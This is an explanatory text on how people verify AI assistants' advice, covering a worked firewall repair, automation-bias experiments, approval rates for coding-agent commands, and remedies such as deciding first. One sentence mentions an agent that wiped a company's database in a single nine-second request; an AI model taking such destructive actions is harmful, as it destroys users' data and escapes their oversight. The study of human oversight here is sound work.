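The assistant chooses its own citations, so they are less independent than they look. A link can lead to a real page that supports the suggestion but covers the wrong version, such as Apache 2.2 when the employee runs 2.4. To catch this, the employee has to open the page, find the relevant sentence and check the version number. Stack Overflow found that 93% of respondents thought it at least somewhat important for AI answers to name their sources, including 52% who thought it very important. But when it asked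 how people's use of its site had changed, only 16% said they visited more in order to check the sources of AI answers, though others may check elsewhere.

To find answers, 83% of respondents search online and 70% ask an AI agent, so at least 53% do both. These figures don't show whether people compare the results. Many may turn to a second source only when the first doesn't help. Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* reports that 35% of developers in the 2025 survey went to Stack Overflow after having trouble with an AI answer.

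For specific answers, 72% of the 2026 respondents ask coworkers and 60% use documentation. The employee should ask her colleague too. The official manual may explain what an option does at least as well as he can, but he knows why he closed part of the firewall. He is also an independent source, as long as he doesn't ask the same assistant.

The last four checks in the table use the software itself, and they catch different problems. A trial on a copy can reveal a valid setting that has the wrong effect, while a syntax check or the error messages from a failed deployment can't. This is probably why a simulation reduced new damage in Asadli and colleagues' test.

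### The firewall item, step by step

Suppose the employee has ruled out the first two causes on her list, because the web service is running and the certificate is still valid. For the third, she was supposed to request the home page from "another computer", which is too vague because the firewall may treat computers in the office differently from customers'. She turns off the Wi-Fi on her phone so that it uses the mobile network, then tries to open the site, but it doesn't load.

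Her server runs Ubuntu and uses iptables, a standard Linux program for firewall rules. It compares incoming traffic with its rules from top to bottom, and the first accepting or rejecting rule that matches settles what happens. The assistant proposes a new rule for port 443, the numbered channel for secure web traffic:

`-A INPUT -p tcp --dport 443 -j ACCEPT`

She could paste in the full command and hope. Instead, she takes seven steps.

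1. **Read the current rules.** The command `iptables -S` prints them in order. One rule accepts remote logins, another accepts everything from the office's own network, and the last rejects everything else. There is no rule for port 443.
2. **Save them.** `iptables-save` prints the complete rules in a form that the server can load again. She stores them in a file and makes a second copy to edit.
3. **Look up the options.** She uses the manual on the server, because it belongs to the installed version. `-A` adds a rule at the end of the list, and `--dport` sets the port that the traffic is going to. The proposed rule appears to be correct.
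4. **Preview the change.** She adds the rule after the others in the second file and compares the two files. They differ by one line. Then `iptables-restore --test` reads the new file without putting it into effect, and reports no errors.
5. **Keep a second session open.** She logs in to the server from another window and leaves it alone. If the new rules block new logins, a connection that is already open will usually still work, and she can use it to restore the saved file.
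6. **Apply the rules with an automatic rollback.** `iptables-apply` puts the new rules into effect and restores the old ones unless she confirms in time. Its standard limit is ten seconds, so she sets it to two minutes to leave time for testing.
7. **Test from outside.** Before confirming, she opens a third session to make sure that new logins work. Then she tries the home page again on her phone, still without Wi-Fi.

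The login works, but the phone gets no answer. The new rule is at the end of the list, below the rule that rejects everything else, so traffic from customers never reaches it.

Every earlier check passed, and each result was accurate for what it tested. The options do what the manual describes. The file contains one new line, as she intended, and its syntax is valid because iptables allows an accepting rule anywhere in the list, even where it can have no effect. New logins work because the rule for them is higher up. If she had tested from a colleague's computer, the site would have loaded because a rule near the top covers the office network. She would probably then have confirmed the change and told everyone that the site was back.

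The employee looked up what each option does but had no reason to wonder about the order of the rules, so she missed a problem that an experienced administrator would have spotted in step 1 or step 3. She can still fix it without working out the cause herself. She lets the two minutes run out, and the old rules return. She then gives the assistant the list of rules and tells it that the site loads in the office but not on a mobile network, which is much more informative than "not answering". The assistant now has a good chance of identifying that the line must go above the final rule. She moves it, repeats steps 4 to 7, and the home page appears on her phone.

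If these checks take 20 minutes and her time costs 30 euros an hour, they cost ten euros. In the earlier firewall example, an unchecked change had an expected loss of 100 euros, so the checks pay for themselves if they catch more than one in ten wrong rules. A rule that does nothing is one of the cheaper mistakes, since it leaves the site as it was. Rules that lock her out of the server or let strangers in are more expensive. The rollback restores her access after a lockout, but the phone test doesn't detect whether a rule lets strangers in or whether it will still be there after a restart.

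### When checking is cheap and when it is dear

Verification is easy when the result is visible at once and the step can be undone. The firewall rule meets both conditions when it comes to letting customers in. The employee can see within seconds whether the page loads, and a wrong rule can do damage for no more than two minutes. If she couldn't undo the change, she would find out from the same test that something had gone wrong, but only after the harm was done. She needs to check a step such as deleting old data before she takes it.

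Security settings are harder to verify because they work by preventing things from happening. The home page loads whether the firewall rule is correct or the firewall is off, so the employee has to try things that should fail, such as opening the accounts program's login page from her phone. She can test only what she thinks of. A server has 65,535 numbered ports for the kind of connection that websites use. A port scanner, a program that tries them one after another, can check more of them than she could by hand, but it can't determine which ports are open for a good reason.

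The reliable way to check a backup is to restore it on a different machine and look for last week's records. Backup programs usually report that they have finished, but that message only shows that the program wrote a file, not that the file contains the right data or that anyone can restore it. The test may take half a day the first time, and a small office will be tempted to put it off until it needs the backup.

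Rare failures are the most expensive to rule out. Suppose that, after the update, the web service fails to start in one restart out of a hundred. The chance of ten successful restarts in a row is then

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

so ten successes are almost no evidence that the fault has gone. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a hundred, the employee would need about 300 restarts without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Nobody is going to do that. It makes more sense to let another computer load the home page every five minutes and send her a message when it fails. This won't prevent the fault, but it shortens the time until she knows about it. A calendar reminder two weeks before the certificate expires does the same for automatic renewal.

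When a suggestion is easy to test, it matters little that the employee isn't a specialist. She would have to know how iptables works to judge the proposed rule, but she can test its effect because she is the expert on what the website should do. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't assess a brake repair can still try the brakes in an empty car park before driving home.

Beginners can still misread a test because the browser may show a stored copy of the page or the phone may have lost its connection. To avoid this, they can run the same test before the change and check that the phone can load another site. If the home page failed on the phone before the new rule and loads after it, the rule very probably made the difference. If the page loaded both times, the test doesn't show whether the rule had any effect.

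A beginner also needs to know which tests to run. The employee might not have thought to turn off the Wi-Fi. In Chen and colleagues' study, one participant with no technical background who saw only the agent's raw output found checking it "too complex for beginners".

### Tools that propose the checks

Chen and colleagues built MUSE to help users verify an agent's data analysis. MUSE is an AI system that runs beside the agent as it works. It sorts the agent's long log into stages, which the user can view at five levels of detail, from a title to the full code. It also marks suspicious steps with a warning and suggests ways to repair them.

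To check a result, the user highlights it and chooses "Help me verify". MUSE proposes several checks, and the user selects one that seems worthwhile. If necessary, MUSE writes a small program for the check, so the user doesn't have to know how to write it. MUSE runs the program in a separate workspace so it doesn't alter the agent's work.

That choice can still go wrong. In an invented example from the paper, a sales manager wants to check a score that measures how well a forecast matches past sales. He chooses to have it recalculated because that seems fastest, and he is reassured when MUSE confirms the figure. But if the agent had prepared the sales data badly, a second calculation from the same data could give the same score. Like the syntax check on the firewall rules, recalculation is reliable but limited, since it tests only the arithmetic.

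In the experiment, five participants saw the agent's raw log and five used MUSE. The other five used a version of DiLLS, an earlier tool that summarizes an agent's activity in layers. The researchers gave this version the same method of detecting suspicious steps as MUSE, but no built-in help for checking or repairing them.

| | Raw log | DiLLS | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
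| Average time per task | 26.2 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 17.0 minutes |
| Warnings shown in total | none | 39 | 36 |
| Average number of warnings fixed | not applicable | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Users were significantly faster with MUSE than with the raw log (p = 0.035), but their small lead over DiLLS users could easily be chance (p = 0.875). MUSE users fixed significantly more warnings than DiLLS users (p = 0.012), yet both groups completed the same number of tasks correctly. Most of the benefit may therefore come from clear summaries and warnings. The proposed checks can't have contributed much, since the five MUSE users asked for one only five times in ten tasks.

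MUSE users nevertheless trusted the results significantly more than DiLLS users did. With five people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference in accuracy, so the extra trust may have been deserved. But a tool that raises trust without raising accuracy would do harm because people would stop looking sooner.

Users also acted mostly on warnings with an obvious fix, such as a warning that the agent had tested a forecast on only one division of the data, which led to seven requests for changes. Warnings about what the data meant led to only two changes and one question, although unverified assumptions about the structure of the data were the most common mistake. Similarly, the employee couldn't act on a warning that a firewall rule "may be too broad" unless someone told her what the rule was supposed to allow.

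Chen and colleagues report that technical experience made no significant difference to how long people took or how often they restarted, but their results for individual participants suggest that it affected whether people succeeded. The six experienced participants completed all 12 of their tasks, while the nine others completed 11 of 18. Among those nine, the three with the raw log completed 1 of 6 tasks, and the six with either tool completed 10 of 12. The samples are very small, and the tasks and models varied between participants, but the results fit the idea that people like the employee gain the most from software that points them to what needs checking.

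MUSE handles data analysis, where a program can repeat a calculation without touching the original. A tool on the office's server couldn't have run the decisive firewall test, which had to come from outside the network. But the employee can get some of the same help from an ordinary assistant if, before she changes anything, she asks how to check from a customer's position whether the repair worked. The assistant may propose a bad test, since the same model proposed the repair. If the test is good, though, the result comes from her phone, and the model can't influence whether the page loads.

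## Whether people correct wrong advice

The test from outside the network helps the employee only if she acts on the result. The assistant has told her why the new firewall rule will let customers in, but the page doesn't load on her phone, so she has to decide whether to believe the assistant or the test. Experiments in cockpits, laboratories and hospitals show that people in this position often follow the automated advice.

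Automation bias is following the aid instead of other evidence, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is doing what the aid says although available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the assistant identifies the certificate as the cause, and the employee renews it although the file gives an expiry date next spring. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not mention it, as when the server displays a warning about a full disk at every login and she ignores it because her list has no item about disks.

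Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that following bad advice counts as automation bias only when the person could have consulted evidence against the aid. They separate a weak form, in which people never look at that evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of it and follow the aid anyway. In the 2003 Iraq War, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system acted on its threat classifications although they had noticed that some displays were wrong. Patriot missiles hit a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. The employee who never opens the certificate file needs a reason to look, but another reminder to look won't help if she reads the date and renews the certificate anyway.

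### The engine shutdown in the simulator

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), the best-known experiment on automation bias, compared crews who used a paper checklist with crews who used one of two electronic ones during an engine problem in a simulated flight. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with the traditional checklist.

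Later accounts differ in the details. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages but states only that the pilots shut down "an engine", and it counts crews in one group and pilots in the other.

The percentages may also be based on very few people. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes an experiment in a NASA simulator with twelve crews from one airline and the same three kinds of checklist. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each completed item. The other sensed which items were complete and marked them automatically. If the engine figures come from these twelve crews, divided equally among the three checklists, then 75% is three crews out of four and 25% is one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

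Mosier and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a checklist discourages crews from gathering information if it encourages them to read the state of the aircraft from the list instead of from the aircraft itself. They give the same warning about steps that crews carry out from memory. An office employee who reads "certificate: valid" in an agent's summary without opening the file is in much the same position as a pilot with the self-marking checklist.

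Pilots also misjudged their own behaviour. In another simulation that Aviation Today describes, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false message from the aircraft's alerting system. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits were also likely to "remember" signs that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people report how carefully they check AI output.

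### Eighty students and an aid that was usually right

Larger experiments followed, with students instead of pilots. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes one in which 80 undergraduates flew a much simplified aircraft on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target and had to press a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. They had ten seconds to respond to a red gauge before it returned to normal.

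Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others, so it was right on 88. It is usually described as 94% reliable, but that figure counts only one kind of failure at a time.

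The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although accurate gauges were on the same screen. Almost a quarter followed all six. Yet the group with the aid scored higher overall. The table breaks down the scores, and its figures for the two sets of six events are calculated from Skitka's averages.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
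| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The students got about eleven events right because of the aid and about six wrong because of it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) apparently describes the same experiment, and its abstract states that the students without the aid did better. Those students did better on the events the aid got wrong, but not overall.

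A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88 out of 100. The real students, who could check the aid against perfect instruments, scored 88.67. If they had followed the aid where it was right and done as well as the unaided group on the other twelve events, they would have scored about 95. Human checking therefore added less than one of the roughly seven points it could have added.

The students also underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. A notice under the chat window that AI can make mistakes would therefore have given them no new information. Students made more errors of both kinds if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges, and fewer if they thought a larger share of its instructions were wrong.

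The employee has more time than these students, who had to keep hold of a joystick and respond within seconds, but that may help her less than it seems. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found automation bias among people with only one task to do, such as reading a heart trace. The employee also has to run a test to get the right answer, which the students could see on the screen at all times.

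### A second person, an order and a label

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several ways of getting people to check the aid. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Every student also received one of three kinds of training. One group was told that they could check the aid against the instruments, and the other two that they must. One of these two groups was also taught about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them.

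On average, the students followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither the label nor the second person made a significant difference. The average was 3.84 after "can check" training, 3.31 after "must check" training and 2.59 after training that explained the errors. Only the last group did significantly better. Explaining the errors raised d, the chance of catching a wrong step in the earlier formula, from 0.36 to 0.57.

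That is a large improvement for a few minutes of training, but the trained students still followed more than two wrong instructions out of five. The training had no effect on omission errors, and students made an average of 1.85 out of six. This makes sense, because a missing instruction, unlike a wrong one, gives people nothing to check.

The result for pairs is discouraging for an office that wants a colleague to watch the employee work. However, Skitka gave the co-pilots 75 multiplications to do during the flight, so they had little chance to watch. They also saw the same screen and aid as the pilots. A colleague who loads the website from home has evidence that the employee doesn't.

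### Doctors with wrong AI answers

Most recent trials with deliberately wrong advice come from medicine. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and let them consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output, so the trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect of the errors.

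The form of the advice can matter a great deal. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions without help and then with a language model, giving 736 answers each way. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers also looked at cases in which the physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right, separating answers for which the physician thought at least one cited source supported the model from the rest.

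| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the answer | 92% | 35% |

Without a supporting source, the doctors rejected nearly all the wrong advice, but also about two thirds of the right advice. With a supporting source, they accepted most of the right advice and most of the wrong advice. The comparison wasn't randomized, because the doctors judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and a doctor who already found the answer plausible may have been more likely to decide that it did. But the result fits the worry that people stop checking advice when it comes with a citation.

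Experts in another trial gave up far fewer correct judgements. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists looked at tissue samples, estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the cells, and then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. The paper reports those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7% of all assessments.

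The 7% figure isn't comparable with the 65% of correct answers that the physicians gave up when a source supported the model, because many of the 560 assessments were ones in which the AI was right or the specialist was already wrong. The rate would be higher if it counted only cases in which the specialist was initially right and the AI was wrong. Time pressure barely changed the rate but seemed to make the resulting estimates worse, though too little data remained after filtering to test this properly.

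These trials measure what happens when advice is wrong. Over a working day, most advice may be right, and then the question is whether people do better with the AI than alone.

### Penda Health's advisory assistant

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult with OpenAI. The assistant reads the clinician's notes during a visit and responds with a green, yellow or red signal. Red means it has found a possible serious problem, and the clinician must look at its comment before going on. The clinician still makes every decision, and has usually written down a diagnosis or treatment before the assistant comments.

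*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Better records don't necessarily mean healthier patients, and patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. The assistant used OpenAI's model, so OpenAI had an interest in a good result.

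At first, many clinicians left red signals unresolved. Penda then had colleagues explain the tool, tracked how people used it and recognized those who used it well. The share of visits that ended with a red signal fell from 35–40% to about 20%. Without these measures, much of the advice would have gone unused. The office has no one to take such measures. Its employee also has to ask for help herself, so she gets no signal if she makes a mistake without asking.

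### People, AI, and the two together

People who make fewer errors with AI than without it may still do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, person or AI. Combinations did better than this benchmark when people were better than the AI and worse when the AI was better, presumably because people then overruled good advice.

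Most of those experiments predate current language models, but later medical trials suggest the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three of them. In the first (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second (2025), doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. The third, by Everett and colleagues (2026), compared an AI that gave its opinion first with one that gave it second. Doctors diagnosed better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but again did not automatically outperform the AI.

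This is a good reason to let a capable agent decide, at least where a wrong decision would do little harm. It is a weaker reason in the case of the office's server, because these trials mostly give the doctor and the AI the same written case, so the doctor has no extra information about the patient. The employee knows that the accounts program runs on the same server, and she can look at her phone. The trials also count every mistake equally, while she mainly needs to stop the few that would do serious harm.

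### How often people approve what an agent proposes

Approving commands is another form of checking, and agent programs record it. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic took this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people approve by habit, and built a system that uses a second model to screen commands.

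The 93% approval rate doesn't show how well people check. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests are wrong. A careful user might refuse all 5, plus 2 good ones by mistake. A careless user might refuse 7 good requests and approve all 5 wrong ones. Both approve 93%, but d is 1 for the careful user and 0 for the careless one. To tell them apart, someone would have to plant wrong requests and see who refuses them.

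According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. That works when the trouble is visible and slow, but PocketOS lost its database in a single request that took nine seconds.

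### Remedies and what they cost

Making people decide before they see the advice is a well-supported remedy for over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists it among "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they can accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. In one, people had to decide first, in another they had to wait for the AI's answer, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. Together, the designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to leave them out.

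Deciding first doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice. The tissue specialists had all recorded their own estimates, and they still dropped 38 correct judgements. Deciding first is also harder for the employee, who may have no opinion about firewalls. She can at least write down what she has seen before she reads the answer, such as the site loading in the office but not on her phone.

Explanations help people correct wrong AI advice less than their popularity suggests. *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, even when pictures showed what the AI had responded to. Jabbour and colleagues reported in 2023 that accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points without the pictures and 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another study that *AI Consilium* summarizes,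 explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations themselves contained errors.

*Trusting the Tool* gives an exception: explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. An explanation such as "The certificate expired on 3 March; the date is in this file" makes checking easy because the employee can open the file. Even a well-written paragraph on how firewalls treat different kinds of traffic doesn't give the employee an easy way to check the answer.

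Checklists can reduce forgetting in a cockpit, and one for users of AI might reduce over-reliance. *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 14 radiographers, who take X-rays and often give a first reading of them. They interpreted five sets of bone and joint images with AI feedback, which was a map of the areas the AI had focused on. They then interpreted the same five sets with the AI and a checklist that reminded them to look at soft tissue, bone, joints and the AI's output.

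Eleven of the 14 participants scored the same as before, and three did worse. Across all 70 readings, correct diagnoses fell from 51 to 47, but the difference was not significant. Some participants became more confident and others less so. Nine of the 14 still rated the checklist and the AI together as the most useful arrangement.

The study provides little evidence about whether people catch AI errors, because it contained none. The AI was right on only 57.1% of the images in the original pool, but the researchers used only those images. A checklist that made people more suspicious of the AI could therefore only do harm in this experiment. Testing whether such a checklist helps would require repeating the experiment with images the AI got wrong included.

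The table compares the remedies by their measured effects. The costs are rough judgements for a small office.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Verify" label (Skitka) | No significant effect | Almost nothing |
| Second person with the same aid (Skitka) | No significant effect | Another person's time |
| Order to check (Skitka) | 3.31 wrong instructions followed out of 6, against 3.84; not significant | Almost nothing |
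| Training about both kinds of error (Skitka) | 2.59 against 3.84; no effect on omission errors | Minutes, once |
| Visual explanations (Jabbour and colleagues) | Loss of accuracy 9.1 points instead of 11.3; not significant | A little reading |
| Deciding first and similar designs (Buçinca and colleagues) | Less over-reliance than with explanations | A minute or more each time, and users dislike it |
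| Checklist for AI users (McLaughlin and colleagues) | 47 correct readings out of 70, against 51; not significant | A second look at every case |

Most of these experiments counted only how often people followed wrong advice, so a remedy could score well just by making people reject all advice. Jovchevski and colleagues note that people sometimes do this unprompted after seeing an algorithm make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are. The physicians who ignored two thirds of the model's unsupported but correct answers likewise missed good advice by being cautious.

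So the training gives the most benefit for the effort, though Skitka tested it on students right after they received it. Writing down her own observations first also takes the employee very little time. Neither makes her reliable enough to be the only protection for data that the office can't replace.

### Who takes the blame

Some critics think the person in such an arrangement is there mainly to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even with little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and its makers. She compares this to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused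 on the mistakes of the operators and pilots.

Green (2022) makes a similar argument about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms, for example in decisions about benefits or bail. The evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore do harm by making a flawed algorithm look acceptable and by letting the agency that bought it blame the official overseeing it. He would keep the official but require the agency to show, before it uses the algorithm, that people can oversee it, and to drop the algorithm if they can't.

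Holding people accountable may not make them check advice more carefully. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, and it had no significant effect. When they went back through the data, they found that pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but those pilots may have been more careful people to begin with. An employer probably can't produce that attitude just by assigning responsibility.

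The reply is that even poor checking catches some errors. Even the students who could check but had no special training resisted more than two wrong instructions out of six. When a mistake would cost thousands of euros, catching a third of them is worth a lot. Someone is also still to blame if the person is removed, because somebody chose to let the agent act. Green's officials work through cases that an algorithm sends them, whereas the employee asked for the list, wants the website back and will see whether it works, so she has a reason to check regardless of who would be at fault.

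This reply holds only if she can stop a bad step. She needs time to run the test before the change becomes permanent, which the two-minute rollback gave her. She also needs to know enough to say what the step should do, and to have evidence that doesn't come from the assistant. And she must be free to refuse without having to justify it to a manager who has already told customers that the site will be back by noon.

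When one of these is missing, the arrangement is at fault, not the person. Jovchevski and colleagues make this point about the Israeli military's Lavender system, whose analysts reportedly approved AI-generated targets after a few seconds each. If the analysts had no reasonable chance to verify a target, Jovchevski and colleagues would call the resulting deaths wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. On a much smaller scale, the same applies to an office that has an employee approve 200 agent commands a day between phone calls.

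Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee that people will check advice well. The students in Skitka's study were short of time, but they could see perfectly accurate gauges, knew how to read them and were free to ignore the aid. They still followed most of its wrong instructions.

### Whether relying on AI erodes the skill to check it

People who rely on AI may also lose the knowledge they need to check its advice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after.

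A fall of six percentage points among experienced doctors is worrying, but the study compared two periods without assigning anyone at random. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first, and the doctors' workload may have changed. The study also does not show how the same doctors performed with the AI switched on.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on learning, in which 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people most need to check an AI's work. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster at the tasks. Shen and Tamkin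 both worked with Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to want this result.

People may not notice what they have failed to learn. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on office-type tasks in which fluent AI help left people feeling strongly that they understood, though they had learned the least. An employee who has repaired her server three times by following an assistant's checklists could easily believe she knows how it works.

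The Nairobi clinics provide evidence in the other direction. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the assistant's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. The clinicians seem to have learned to avoid the problems it repeatedly flagged, though they may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger a red signal. The assistant commented on work they had already done, whereas the Polish doctors had help while they were looking.

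Scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment also varied with how participants used the assistant. Those who handed it the whole task or had it fix their errors mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, scored 65% or more. The groups were small and participants chose their own methods, so those who asked better questions may already have been better learners. The office's employee had few server skills to lose, but she can still choose whether to paste the corrected firewall rule or first ask why its position in the list matters.

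## What to put on the list, and in what order

The employee can ask the assistant to improve the list by putting quick tests before slow ones, leaving out tests that change the server, or adding what to do if none of the tests finds a fault. Studies of fault-finding, medicine and aviation help show which of these requests are worth making.

### Likely causes and quick tests

Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that the web service has stopped, and checking takes one minute. There is a 0.3 probability that the certificate has expired, and checking takes two minutes. The firewall is the most likely cause, at 0.5, but checking it takes 20 minutes because she has to find the rules and work out what they do. Working from the most likely cause to the least likely, as she might well do, is on average the slowest of the six possible orders.

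To find the quickest order, she divides the probability of each cause by the time it takes to test, and starts with the highest result. This is the basic rule of a method for planning repairs that *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1995) presented to computer scientists. A year earlier, *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) had reported using the method on printing problems, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines.

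| Cause | Probability (f) | Minutes to test (t) | f/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service not running | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 |
| Expired certificate | 0.3 | 2 | 0.150 |
| Firewall rule | 0.5 | 20 | 0.025 |

The employee always runs the first test, but she runs each later one only if she hasn't found the cause yet. Her average time is therefore

t₁ + (1 − f₁)t₂ + (1 − f₁ − f₂)t₃

In the order of the table, that comes to

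1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.6 minutes

If she starts with the likeliest cause, it is

20 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 21.2 minutes

To see why the rule works, take two neighbouring items, A and B, and let R be the probability that she still hasn't found the cause when she reaches them. Testing A and then B adds R·t_A + (R − f_A)t_B to the average time, while the opposite order adds R·t_B + (R − f_B)t_A. The terms with R are the same in both, so A should come first if f_A·t_B is greater than f_B·t_A, which is the same as

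f_A/t_A > f_B/t_B

Swapping two adjacent items doesn't affect the time she spends on any other item, so she can keep swapping until the ratios fall from top to bottom, and no swap will make the list slower.

The probabilities can be rough. With these test times, the firewall would come before the certificate only if it were more than ten times as likely to be the cause. This helps because nobody has measured how often each fault occurs in offices like this one, and a model's stated probabilities may be poorly calibrated. The times are easier to estimate and often differ more than the probabilities do.

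A good clue can still change the order. If nothing loaded and the browser gave no warning, the probability of being the cause might be only 0.03 for the certificate and 0.77 for the firewall. Their ratios would be 0.015 and about 0.039, so the firewall test should come before the certificate test even though it takes ten times as long.

It can also help to make some general observations before testing any particular cause. The 1996 paper *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013, online version) gives the example of a car that won't start. The driver might first try the radio or the headlights to learn about the electrical system. Similarly, the employee could load the home page in the office and then on her phone without Wi-Fi. A certificate warning would point to the certificate. If the page loaded only in the office, that would point to the firewall, and if it loaded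 in neither place, that would point to the web service.

Suppose this takes one minute, always points to the right cause, and she then runs that cause's own test to confirm it. The average is

1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11.8 minutes

She saves less than a minute because she still has to read the firewall rules in half of the cases. If looking around took two minutes, she would lose time overall.

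### Tests that can do damage

The cost of a test can include the damage it might do. Suppose the assistant suggests a dry run of the certificate renewal instead of reading the expiry date. The dry run also takes two minutes, but it may restart the web service. If the service has a 5% chance of not starting again and a repair would cost 200 euros, the expected damage is ten euros, or 20 minutes of the employee's time at 30 euros an hour.

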